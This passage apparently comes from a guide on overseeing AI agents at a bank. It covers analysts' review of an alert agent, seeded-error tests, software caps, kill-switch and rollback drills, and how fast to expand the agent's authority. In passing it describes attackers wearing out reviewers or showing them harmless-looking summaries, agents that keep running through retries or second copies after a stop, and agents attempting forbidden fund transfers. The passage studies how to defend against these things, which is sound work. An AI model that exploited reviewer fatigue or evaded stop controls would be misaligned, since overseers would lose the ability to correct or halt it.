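When analysts have to explain each override, the bank learns where the agent goes wrong, but disagreeing with the agent becomes more work than agreeing. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The invented bank already asks analysts for a sentence explaining every closure. It can ask for one on every escalation too, so that accepting and overruling the agent take about the same effort.

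Even a well-designed screen can fail if reviewers have too many requests to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but did not make clear what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

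Overloaded reviewers approve too much even without AI. Worledge and colleagues used cases from a Los Angeles court, where they estimate that attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. The court rejected none of the 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although the researchers found 6 with defects serious enough to bar judgment.

One remedy is to ask people about fewer cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. This depends on the agent correctly identifying which actions are uncertain. The alert agent gave its wrong answer on the bakery with 91% confidence, so a rule that sent only low-confidence alerts to analysts would probably have missed the error. In the advise stage, an analyst still decides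 every alert. Until the bank has tested the quality of analysts' reviews, it should not use all the time the agent saves to give each analyst more alerts.

### Measuring the review

The bank can calculate the measures below separately for each analyst team, type of alert and direction of recommendation. It should leave out deliberate test cases and alerts on which the analyst decided before seeing the agent's answer.

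| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Recommendations accepted unchanged, divided by all shown | High when the agent is good or when reviewers don't check |
| Edit rate | Recommendations accepted with minor changes to the reasons or draft, divided by all shown | People may correct the wording without checking the facts |
| Override rate | Recommendations rejected or materially changed, divided by all shown | Does not reveal who was right |
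| Time to approval | Time from opening the alert to accepting the recommendation; report the median and the fastest tenth | A long pause may be careful reading or a coffee break |
| Override accuracy | Overrides that adjudicators upheld, divided by all adjudicated overrides | Omits errors that the analyst accepted |
| Accepted errors | Wrong recommendations in a random sample of acceptances, divided by the sample size | Needs a large sample when errors are rare |

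Suppose analysts see 16,000 recommendations, and the agent makes as many errors as in the shadow run, with 16 misses and 464 wrong escalations. The analysts override 480 recommendations, and the bank adjudicates all 480.

| Agent recommended | Analyst chose | Overrides | Analyst right | Agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Escalate | 180 | 12 | 168 |
| Escalate | Close | 300 | 290 | 10 |

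An override rate that matches the agent's error rate doesn't show that analysts overrode the right cases. The agent made 480 errors and the analysts made 480 overrides, a rate of 3%, but only 302 of the overrides corrected an error. The other 178 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 178 of the agent's errors went through.

The analysts caught 12 of the agent's 16 misses but created 10 new ones by closing alerts that the agent had correctly escalated. The bank counts one miss as 100 wrong escalations, so review lowers the agent's error score from 2,064 to 1,742. The score would fall much further if the analysts accepted the agent's correct escalations. A bank that checked only for automation bias would not notice the errors analysts introduce by overriding the agent.

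Time to approval is useful mainly for finding reviews that were too short for the analyst to have read the evidence. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair. Law students with the AI assistant, by contrast, were faster and more accurate, so a bank should not assume that slower review is better. It can time a few careful analysts to learn how long the evidence takes to read. If nobody can read the bakery's eleven deposits in less than 20 seconds, an analyst who approved after four seconds did not read them all.

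Counting clicks is a poor substitute, since typing speed and cursor movement in the coding study did not distinguish people who found defects from those who missed them. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable indicators either. People who found defects spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed them, which is consistent with stopping to read or think.

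### When approval does not count

Measures like these determine whether an agent stays at tier T2, where a person approves every material action, or counts as T3 because people approve by reflex. For T2, Hsu and colleagues expect the approval log to show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. They also look at the quality of a sample of reviews, and at whether the screen names the record an action will affect and shows the consequences.

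The alert agent does not have permission to close a case, but if analysts approve every "close" by reflex, its recommendations effectively close cases. It then has much of the authority of the act stage without having passed the gate to it, and it may lack the protections a real T3 agent needs. Hsu and colleagues would test a T3 agent on whether it asks for help at the right moments and how quickly a person can take competent control. These features may not have been built or tested in an agent meant only to advise.

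If a bank finds that analysts approve the agent's recommendations reflexively, it can give them fewer alerts or require a specific check for known hazards. For example, an analyst might have to confirm the branch locations before closing any alert about repeated cash deposits. If review does not improve, the bank should stop treating analyst approval as a safeguard when it assesses the agent's risk.

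The test does not yet have validated thresholds. Hsu and colleagues list as open questions which log patterns indicate careful review, how the standard should differ by field, and whether tests of complacency predict how people handle unusual cases. A perfect reviewer of an agent that is right 97% of the time would reject only 3% of its recommendations, so a low rejection rate alone does not show inattention. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agents more often. To tell justified acceptance from inattention, the bank needs cases where it knows what the analyst would have done without the agent, and cases where it knows the recommendation is wrong.

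### Cases decided blind

The first kind comes from a blind holdout, a random share of alerts on which the analyst decides without seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent still answers, so these alerts extend the shadow record. Software should choose them, because analysts or managers might pick the easy ones. Once the analyst has recorded her decision, the screen can show her the agent's answer and let her reconsider. The log keeps both of her decisions, but only the first counts as independent.

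If analysts agree with the agent on 96% of alerts when they can't see its recommendation and 99.5% when they can, seeing the recommendation has raised agreement by 3.5 percentage points. Adjudicators can check whether that extra agreement made decisions better or worse.

A holdout of 10% would give the bank 1,600 blind alerts in eight weeks, enough to estimate an unaided escalation rate of about 4% to within roughly one percentage point. But only about 32 of those alerts would need escalation, too few for a useful estimate of the miss rate. If analysts missed 3 of the 32, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. The bank can draw a larger random share from alert types where it expects more misses, as long as it weights each type properly when calculating the overall rate.

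Randomly varying the advice is another way to measure its influence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) designed a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US college. Admissions officers saw an algorithmic score beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied it. A bank with two acceptable versions of its agent could do the same on alerts where they disagree. If analysts' decisions tend to follow whichever version they see, the recommendation influences them more than the evidence in the file does.

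### Seeded errors

The bank can test whether analysts catch wrong recommendations by planting some. In a typical seeded error, software takes an alert that an adjudicator has already marked for escalation and shows an analyst a "close" recommendation with a plausible explanation. If the analyst accepts it, the software blocks the closure. The real alert still goes to an investigator on the normal timetable, so the test does not delay a report.

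The invented bank seeds 200 wrong closes over eight weeks, and analysts catch 150, or 75%. The agent's miss rate after review is its original rate multiplied by the share of misses that reviewers fail to catch. The result depends on whether real misses are as easy to catch as seeded ones:

- **If analysts catch 75% of real misses:** 5% × (1 − 0.75) = 1.25%.
- **If analysts catch 40% of real misses:** 5% × (1 − 0.40) = 3%.

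At 40 deserving alerts a week, that is the difference between 26 and 62 missed cases a year. The 75% catch rate is also below the 90% needed to pass the bank's illustrative gate to the act stage.

Neither estimate allows for new errors by reviewers. In the override example, analysts also caught 75% of the agent's misses (12 of 16), but they added ten misses of their own, so 14 of the 320 deserving alerts (4.4%) were not escalated. The estimates also leave out alerts that both the agent and the analysts missed in the shadow run. If there were 45 of those, the upper figure from the re-review, analysts would probably miss most of them again. If they missed all 45, the miss rate with the original 75% catch rate would be (4 + 45) / 365, or about 13%.

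Real misses may well be harder to catch than seeded ones. In the coding study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a catch rate depends as much on the choice of errors as on the reviewers. The best seeds are the agent's own past misses, with their original explanations, shown to analysts who did not handle those alerts. The bank has only 16 of these, so it will have to construct others, for example by changing the agent's explanation so that it omits a linked account or misstates a date. It should report the catch rate for each type of seeded error.

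Too many seeds can distort the results. The bank plants 25 a week, while the agent makes about two known misses a week, so analysts may become more suspicious than in normal work. This added suspicion may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and across the whole study, catch rates before and after a visible failure were almost the same. Even so, it is sensible to space seeds unpredictably and to analyse separately any that come soon after an analyst has learned of an error.

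Feedback may make analysts better at review. Participants in the same study fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice could explain some of the improvement. If a bank gives similar feedback, it should measure the catch rate again some weeks later to see whether any gain lasts.

An analyst who escalated everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of wrong closes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, avoids this problem by having participants identify aircraft before and after receiving advice that may be right or wrong. The advice comes with high or low confidence and is labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. A bank can similarly include wrong escalations among its seeds and check how often analysts reject correct recommendations.

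Analysts should know in advance that the bank uses seeded errors, but not which alerts contain them. Hsu and colleagues say that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. The small number of seeded errors per analyst also supports these safeguards. With ten analysts, each sees about 20, and one who catches 15 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. The bank can use the results to judge the review process, but they are too uncertain to rank individual staff.

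### The limits of human approval

Some critics conclude from this evidence that a human approver is the weakest safeguard around an agent. People tire, defer to fluent explanations, and remain confident when they are wrong. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers exploiting these weaknesses by wearing reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries. These critics would rely mainly on software to prevent harm, because an agent can't take an action it has no permission for, even if a reviewer approves it by mistake.

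The wealth manager Arca uses a system built on this principle, as its lead AI engineer, Aman Singh, describes in Latent Space's interview *Agents Prompt People* (31 October 2026). Singh says that agents do most of the background work but only analyse and propose solutions, while a human adviser handles trades and any other movement of money. Agents can use some tools on their own, but not for actions that put the client at risk. Singh describes the safety restrictions as "fully deterministic", meaning that fixed rules enforce them and the agent does not decide whether they apply. A task can take up to ten days and pass between several people, so the system keeps a record for each client of what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible.

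Neely (2026), in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*, considers this a more serious answer than another approval queue because the limits do not depend on someone still paying attention late on the ninth day. He adds that the agents cannot write to clients, and notes that these are the company's claims, not verified performance.

Neely's main reservation is that preparing a decision gives the agent influence over it. An adviser who receives a finished plan, with the evidence selected and the options ranked, may approve it without making an independent decision. She may also never hear about a problem the agent failed to raise. For example, if the agent overlooks one of a client's accounts when planning how to pay a tax bill, the adviser may sell investments the client did not need to sell. The software limits on the agent would not prevent this sale, because a person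 makes the trade.

Likewise, removing the alert agent's permission to close cases prevents it from closing them itself, but an analyst could still close the bakery's alert on its advice. Software limits can provide most of the protection against unauthorised actions, but the bank still depends on the quality of the review to catch bad advice.

Neely also asks how junior advisers will learn to recognise a bad plan if agents do all the background analysis. Blind cases help with this as well as with scoring, because they give analysts regular practice at working through an alert from the beginning.

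When there are too many decisions to review each one carefully, people can sometimes review the rules behind them instead. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting fraud and whose analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The bank credits the system with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though that figure does not separate the agent's contribution from the analysts'. An analyst can spend an hour on a proposed rule and test it on past transactions, because one approval covers every payment the rule will later check. A mistaken approval also affects all of those payments, so each rule needs far more scrutiny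 than a single alert.

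## Giving the agent limited authority to act

The alert agent should not close any alerts by itself yet, because neither its miss rate nor the analysts' catch rate has so far met the gate for the act stage. If the bank fixes both problems and the revised agent passes the gate on a new record, the bank will still have to decide how much authority to give it first, because the agent will have built that record while analysts decided every alert.

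*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* compares an agent at this stage to a new employee, who usually begins with supervised, limited or reversible duties. The bank's first grant of authority is similarly limited. The agent may close up to 500 low-risk structuring alerts a week in one team's queue, and staff can reopen them. It can still escalate any of these alerts instead of closing it. Everything else stays in the advise stage.

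A fixed rule classifies alerts as low-risk based on the amount, the customer's history and the completeness of the data. The rule doesn't use the agent's confidence, because that was high on the bakery's alert too. About 1,000 of the 2,000 weekly alerts meet the rule, and the chosen team receives a little over half of those 1,000.

Some supervisors may not accept even this limited authority. KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* says regulators won't let AI make the final decision on a case, and it treats human oversight as mandatory. Yet it also reports that agents are eliminating 80 to 90% of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening, so firms may differ on where clearing a false alarm ends and deciding a case begins. The bank needs to settle this with its lawyers and supervisor before the agent closes anything. If they don't permit closures, the agent stays in the advise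 stage, however good its record is.

### Operating limits

The bank enforces its limits in software that the agent cannot change. One such design is SAFR, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published in July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision and its execution. The checkpoint confirms which registered agent made the request, compares the action with the firm's rules, and then denies, escalates, executes or observes it. A tamper-evident log records the result. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

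**Least-privilege credentials** give the agent only the access its job requires. The alert agent has its own login, which only lets it close alerts on the low-risk list. An analyst's login would also let it open other customers' cases and file reports. Hsu and colleagues also list credentials that expire after a set time and access limited to the current case. If credentials expire weekly, the agent loses its authority unless someone renews them.

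Permissions can also combine in ways nobody intended. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, an agent with several active policies may act if any one of them permits the action. This makes it easy to set a different limit for each supplier. But if someone adds a temporary $50,000 limit and forgets to remove it, the permanent $5,000 limit no longer restrains the agent. The protocol requires a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

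**Caps** limit the value, number and speed of the agent's actions. The alert agent may close only alerts involving less than $20,000, at most 20 an hour and 100 a day. The hourly cap matters most when something breaks, because it limits how many alerts the agent can wrongly close before someone notices.

**Forced escalation** sends certain cases to a person regardless of the agent's conclusion. The bank's triggers include cash deposits at distant branches on the same day, missing branch codes and an open investigation into a linked customer. The bakery's alert would have met the first trigger. Sure also proposes that a system hold, narrow or escalate an action when its sources conflict or its evidence is incomplete.

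### When permitted actions breach a total

Suppose a firm lets each of 50 purchasing agents commit up to $50,000, and wants to limit total commitments to $250,000 a day. A supplier warns of a price rise, and six agents each place a $45,000 order. Each order is within the agent's own limit, but together they come to $270,000. If all 50 agents place the same order, the total is $2.25 million, nine times the daily limit.

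In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a similar fleet, counting only the part of each purchase that the firm could not recover. When each agent was checked separately, the fleet exceeded its $250,000 loss limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the limit, but a fleet of a thousand exceeded it by a factor of 48.

The remedy is a cumulative cap on one running total shared by all agents. The software has to reserve the amount before the action goes ahead. Otherwise, two agents each requesting $20,000 could both see $30,000 remaining and both proceed. *AESP* combines the check and the reservation in a single step, across daily, weekly and monthly totals. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget of this kind kept every run within the limit, provided it charged each purchase correctly. When an attacker split a $1.5 million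 transfer into many small ones, the separate checks let the full amount through, but the shared budget allowed only $459,000.

A shared budget has drawbacks. It allowed only 14% of the purchases in the sudden burst, and once it ran out, ordinary purchases had to wait for it to renew. A person can approve exceptions, but in Mohammadi's design each exception gets its own recorded allowance and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged, so urgent requests don't gradually raise the cap.

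The budget also depends on good estimates of how much the firm could recover. When the event that triggered the burst also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed them within the limit. These are simulated results with invented prices, but the problem is familiar in finance, where one piece of news can make many positions lose value at once.

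Structuring exploits the lack of a cumulative limit. Each of the bakery's eleven deposits was below $10,000, but together they came to more than $100,000. Without a cumulative limit of its own, the alert agent could miss this kind of pattern by closing one small alert on the same customer every week. The bank therefore lets it close no more than two alerts per customer in 90 days, counting linked accounts as one customer, and sends the third to an analyst.

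Limits on combined results can also cover outcomes other than money, such as differences in approval rates. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit-scoring components that each treated applicants with the same score identically. The components' estimates were less certain for people with short credit histories, and the components became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew to 41 percentage points, well above the chosen limit of 5, though no component failed its own check. Monitoring the overall gap and restricting the worst components held it at 5.2 points. The simulated monitor could measure the gap directly, but a real lender would have to estimate it from incomplete data.

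### Testing the stop and the rollback

The bank has to be able to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation. It does this by revoking the agent's credentials in the case system, because an instruction to stop might sit unread behind a queue of tasks. The survey reported in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that many banks have no kill switch at all. In that article Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, says a kill switch isn't a control unless it has been tested in production. He argues that a bank also needs a rehearsed playbook covering who has the authority to stop the agent, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and customers.

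The bank should test stopping the agent during a working day, partway through a batch. Staff record the time from the decision to stop until the agent closes its last alert. They check that no retry, queued task or second copy of the agent keeps running, and that the unfinished alerts reach analysts. They repeat the test with the usual manager absent. Without the agent, the team has 500 more alerts a week, which at 12 minutes each would occupy two and a half analysts full time. If the bank has already moved those analysts elsewhere, its managers will hesitate to stop the agent.

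Stopping the agent usually takes much less time than noticing that it needs to be stopped. At 20 closures an hour, five more go through during a 15-minute stop, but 200 go through if a fault goes unnoticed for two days. Mohammadi found the same problem with an automatic breaker that halted the fleet once observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended 3% over the limit when the breaker had instant information, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the information was delayed by as long as the burst of purchases lasted. A breaker is still useful, but most of the protection has to come from caps that apply before each action.

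To test the rollback, staff reopen one day's closures and confirm that all 100 return to the right queue with their original dates and evidence. They also check for effects of a closure that reopening the case may not reverse, such as the monitoring system lowering the customer's risk score or suppressing similar alerts. A rollback can also take more work than planned. After six weeks, reviewing all 3,000 closures again would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one analyst.

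Some actions can't be rolled back. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits code to a version-controlled repository, where engineers can restore the previous version, with one that sends commands to a chemical process. Closing an alert is only partly reversible, because staff can restore the record but can't undo any laundering that continued while the alert was closed.

### Software safe states and human fallback

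When an agent cannot continue, either a person takes over or software puts the system into a safe state, which limits further harm until someone can deal with the problem. For the alert agent, the safe state is an open alert in an analyst's queue.

The main argument for relying on software is that people who rarely have to step in tend to do so slowly. A person who takes ten minutes to understand a problem cannot stop a payment that settles in two seconds. Their skills also fade without practice. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend testing overseers' competence before automation begins, then requiring regular practice and recertification.

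However, software can enter a safe state only when something triggers it. If the agent misreads a file and confidently closes the alert, the software reports no error and reaches no limit. The software would not catch the bakery's alert if nobody had written the rule about distant branches, whereas an experienced analyst might notice the branches without being told to look.

Some jobs also have no obviously safe state. Holding a suspicious payment stops a fraud but can also leave a company's staff unpaid. Leaving alerts open is safe for a day, but after several weeks the backlog could make the bank miss filing deadlines. Hsu and colleagues expect evidence that a system can halt dangerous actions, limit damage, preserve important data, reverse changes and recover fully. A bank should test these abilities for each action, including how long the system can remain in its safe state without causing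 harm.

For the alert agent, the best arrangement is to let software stop the work and a person decide when it restarts. The person then has time to read the evidence, and the bank does not depend on anyone reacting quickly.

### Scoring closures that nobody reviews

Once the agent closes alerts alone, the bank has no human decisions to compare with the agent's. It therefore re-reviews a random sample of 50 closures a week. Software draws the sample after the agent has acted, so the agent cannot treat those cases differently. The adjudicators work blind from the original snapshots, as in the shadow stage. The bank also mixes alerts that analysts closed or escalated into the set they review.

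After six weeks without an error, there are 300 clean checks, and the rule of three puts the rate of wrong closures below about 1%. The agent has closed 3,000 alerts by then, so up to about 30 could be wrong. The more exact figure is 28, because a 10% sample misses each wrong closure with probability 0.9 and so has about a 5% chance (0.9^28) of missing all 28.

The table applies the same calculation to other sampling rates, allowing 15 minutes per re-review.

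| Re-reviews a week | Share of closures | Weeks to 300 checks | Closures by then | Wrong closures a clean record could hide | Reviewer hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 15 | 7,500 | 73 | 5 |
| 50 | 10% | 6 | 3,000 | 28 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 20% | 3 | 1,500 | 13 | 25 |
| 300 | 60% | 1 | 500 | 3 | 75 |

Every row takes 75 hours of review in total and gives roughly the same 1% bound, but at a lower sampling rate the agent closes more alerts before the bank reaches that bound. The bank should therefore sample heavily at first and reduce the rate later. It can't review everything for long, because re-reviewing all 500 closures would take 125 hours a week and the agent saves only 100. It also shouldn't expand the agent's authority after the single week in the last row, because that week might not include a month-end.

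If the bank keeps sampling 10% of closures, it could find no errors and still have missed about 28 wrong closures, however long the clean record lasts. After a year, that would be 28 in 26,000 closures instead of 28 in 3,000, so the possible error rate falls with time. To reduce the number of errors it could have missed, the bank would have to sample a larger share of closures.

One wrong closure in the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. To bring it back below 1%, the bank would need 473 checks in total with no further error, which would take until the tenth week. A sudden decline in the agent's accuracy may also take time to show up in the sample. If the agent begins to close ten alerts a week wrongly, a week's 50 re-reviews have about a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

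A 1% bound on wrong closures is also much weaker than a 1% bound on the miss rate, because very few low-risk alerts deserve escalation. If only 0.5% do, an agent that closed every alert unread would be wrong 0.5% of the time and have a 22% chance of six clean weeks. To check that the agent is still reading the files, the bank can add old alerts known to deserve escalation and use software to block the agent from closing them. It should report those results separately, as it does with other constructed cases.

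Berkovic's *AML Quality Assurance*, a vendor's guide to checking closed alerts, notes that no regulator publishes a benchmark error rate or minimum sample size. A bank therefore has to justify its own. The guide also describes a $125 million penalty FinCEN imposed on UBS Financial Services in August 2026, in a case where a gap in quality control over report generation led to about two years of missed alerts. Sampling closed alerts cannot reveal an alert that never reached the queue, so the bank should also reconcile the number of alerts its monitoring system raises with the number the agent receives.

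Other signals can reveal problems that the sample misses:

- **Delayed outcomes:** The bank keeps matching closures against later police requests and branch referrals, though few will have arrived after six weeks.
- **Complaints:** Customers quickly report a wrongly blocked card, but nobody complains that the bank failed to investigate them. Complaints are therefore useful for an agent that blocks cards and nearly useless for one that closes alerts.
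- **Near misses:** If the agent answers "close" and a forced-escalation rule overrides it, the customer's case is safe but the agent was still wrong. The bank has to log the answer before applying the rule, or the rule will hide the error.
- **Blocked attempts:** Hsu and colleagues give the example of a payments agent that tries to move funds and is stopped by software, which logs the attempt. The limit worked, but the agent did not behave as intended. A count of zero is reassuring only if staff have sent a forbidden request themselves and seen it appear in the log.

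Changes in ordinary behaviour can give an earlier warning. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared two monitors in a simulation where an agent's mix of permitted actions shifted before it began to do prohibited things. A monitor that tracked the whole mix raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for one that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers designed the simulation so that the shift came first, so it does not show how often real agents' behaviour changes before a violation. Still, the bank can track the share of alerts the agent closes and the number of records it reads for each one with little effort.

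### How fast to expand

After *n* clean checks, the rate of wrong closures is probably below 3/*n*, so an agent that closes *V* alerts a week could be making up to 3*V*/*n* wrong closures a week. The first grant, of 500 alerts a week after 300 clean checks, allows up to five (3 × 500 / 300). To keep that figure at five, the bank can double the volume each time the number of clean checks doubles, to 1,000 alerts a week after 600 checks and 2,000 after 1,200.

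At 50 checks a week, the bank would reach 600 after twelve weeks. It could then add the second team, which receives the remaining low-risk alerts. This is the easiest expansion to justify, because the agent would be doing the same work on the same kinds of cases. The rule does not apply when the cases or actions change, because the earlier checks may not show how well the agent would do the new work.

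| Expansion | Example | How much of the record carries over | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By value | Raise the limit on alerts from $20,000 to $100,000 | Most of it, if larger cases look similar | Each error can cost more |
| By case type | Add alerts about rapid movement of funds | Little, since the signs of laundering differ | Errors the agent has had no chance to make |
| By action class | Let the agent write to customers | Very little, even if the cases are the same | Harm that staff cannot easily undo |

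Raising the value limit can be riskier than it looks because each error can involve more money even if the error rate doesn't change. Five wrong closures a week could involve up to $100,000 of suspicious deposits at the old limit, but up to $500,000 at the new one. Adding a case type requires new shadow running for that type. Adding an action class also requires new credentials, caps and rollback tests, so it should generally come last. The bank should make one kind of change at a time. If it raises the value limit and adds a case type in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in errors.

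The agent should not be able to trigger any of these changes itself. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues require documented human approval for each increase, plus stress tests, rollback controls, a time limit and, where the stakes are material, independent validation. With a time limit, the authority lapses unless someone reviews the evidence again.

### Authority that firms withhold

People retain some authority no matter how many checks the agent passes. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q1 2026* (2026), at least two thirds of US banking leaders said they had identified high-risk uses where they do not allow agents to make decisions autonomously. The payments agent that Hsu and colleagues describe may investigate exceptions and write internal notes, but its bank does not let it move funds autonomously and requires a person to approve any message to a customer. De la Chica Rodríguez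 and colleagues say that low risk elsewhere should never offset the risk of giving an agent access to payments or the right to take irreversible actions.

Firms set different limits on what agents may do. The SAFR case studies that Rajah & Tann Asia summarises include treasury agents that execute routine transactions within predefined mandates. A transfer between two of a company's own accounts is much easier to recover than a wire to a stranger. A firm can therefore permit only the first by restricting the agent to a list of accounts that the agent cannot edit.

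The alert agent is still permanently barred from making regulatory filings, contacting customers and freezing accounts. The table lists writing to customers only as an example of a new action class, and this bank would not allow it. A letter could reveal to a suspected launderer that the bank is looking at the account, and a rollback could not undo that disclosure.

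## Building a track record in trading

Over a few months, a trading agent's profit depends much more on how the market moved than on how well the agent chose. Scoring trades avoids the alert agent's hardest problem, adjudication, because the market prices them every second. But even a complete and accurate trading record can show almost nothing about skill, so a firm has to base the agent's early promotions on other evidence.

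The three stages carry over to trading, with a backtest before them.

| Step | What the agent does | What the firm can learn | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Trades on past prices and news | Whether the software works and how the agent behaves in a known crisis | Real fills; forecasting, if the model remembers the period |
| Paper trading (shadow) | Records simulated orders at live prices | How the agent behaves when nobody knows what comes next | The effect of its orders on the price; orders that would not fill |
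| Proposals (advise) | Suggests orders that a trader accepts, changes or rejects | Real fills on accepted orders; whether traders catch bad ones | What would happen without the trader |
| Small capital (act) | Sends its own orders within limits | Costs, errors and behaviour after losses | Costs at larger sizes; skill, often for years |

In the advise stage, when the agent proposes trades for a trader to approve, the firm should log every proposal with the current market price, including those the trader rejects. The profit on accepted trades alone reflects the trader's judgement as well as the agent's. The firm should also record the price when the trader approves an order, so that it can separate the cost of any price change during the review from the quality of the agent's proposal.

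### Why paper results flatter an agent

A paper trade usually takes place at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The order never reaches the market, so it always fills and can't move the price. In *The Implementation Shortfall*, Perold (1988) gave that name to the difference between the returns on a paper portfolio and the real one. The shortfall includes commissions, the spread between buying and selling prices, the effect of the firm's own orders on the price, and the profit the firm misses when orders don't fill.

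Suppose an agent decides to buy 10,000 shares when the midpoint is $50.00, and the price ends the day at $50.50. On paper, buying all the shares at the midpoint makes $5,000. If the agent actually gets only 8,000 shares, at an average of $50.06, and pays $40 in commission, it makes $3,480. Of the $1,520 shortfall, $480 comes from worse prices, $40 from commission and $1,000 from the 2,000 shares it never bought. Missed orders tend to be expensive because an order with a price limit is most likely to go unfilled when the price moves away from the limit in the direction the agent predicted.

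The shortfall between paper and real returns can erase a strategy's profit. Patton and Weller (2018) estimated that momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers, cost typical mutual funds 7.2% to 7.6% a year to carry out, enough to eliminate most of the strategies' profit between 1970 and 2016. About half the cost came from the funds' inability to sell short, so a paper account should also obey every restriction that will apply to the real one.

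Research on language-model traders often leaves out trading costs. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none dealt with these costs fully. It cites a reproduction of one such trader, TradingAgents, whose Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Backtests can also mistime news, a problem that live paper trading avoids. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company headlines and sells it short after bad ones. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the rule could use each headline only after its publication time and traded at the next market opening, it lost 0.07%. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close, which the first version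 let the rule trade on at that day's closing price.

The model may also have memorized price moves from the test period. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is statistically consistent with zero. An agent built on this model could do well in a 2022 backtest without being able to forecast anything.

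Hiding company names and dates makes it harder for a model to recall what happened in the market, but the remaining data may still contain enough clues to identify the period. Testing the model only on months after its training cutoff is safer, but the resulting track record is short and must start again with each newly trained model.

Hindsight can also enter through the list of stocks. An equal investment in each of the 56 large companies in Wang's benchmark returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The list contains companies that are large today, and nobody in January 2020 knew which ones those would be.

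Live paper trading removes most of this hindsight, but the simulator can still overstate performance. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of agents that their own laboratory ran. In the second, several hundred agents traded crypto futures, mostly on paper. The simulator assumed no slippage (the difference between the expected price and the price obtained) and no funding payments between holders of these contracts. It also closed failing leveraged positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The fleet still lost $217,000 in seven weeks, which is more informative than a profit would have been because the assumptions favoured the agents.

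### How long a record has to be

The Sharpe ratio is an account's average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. An account that beats cash by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual ratio of 1. Borrowing to double the positions doubles both numbers, so the ratio stays the same apart from the effect of borrowing costs.

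A ratio calculated from a record is only an estimate. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives its standard error for normally distributed returns as √((1 + *SR*²/2)/*n*), where *SR* is the ratio per period and *n* is the number of periods. Daily ratios are so small that the *SR*²/2 term hardly matters. After *T* years, the standard error of the annual ratio is therefore about 1/√*T*. To show with one-sided 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above it:

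*SR* ≥ 1.645/√*T*, so *T* ≥ (1.645/*SR*)².

An annual ratio of 1 therefore needs about 2.7 years of daily returns, and a ratio of 2 needs about eight months. The table gives López de Prado's figures.

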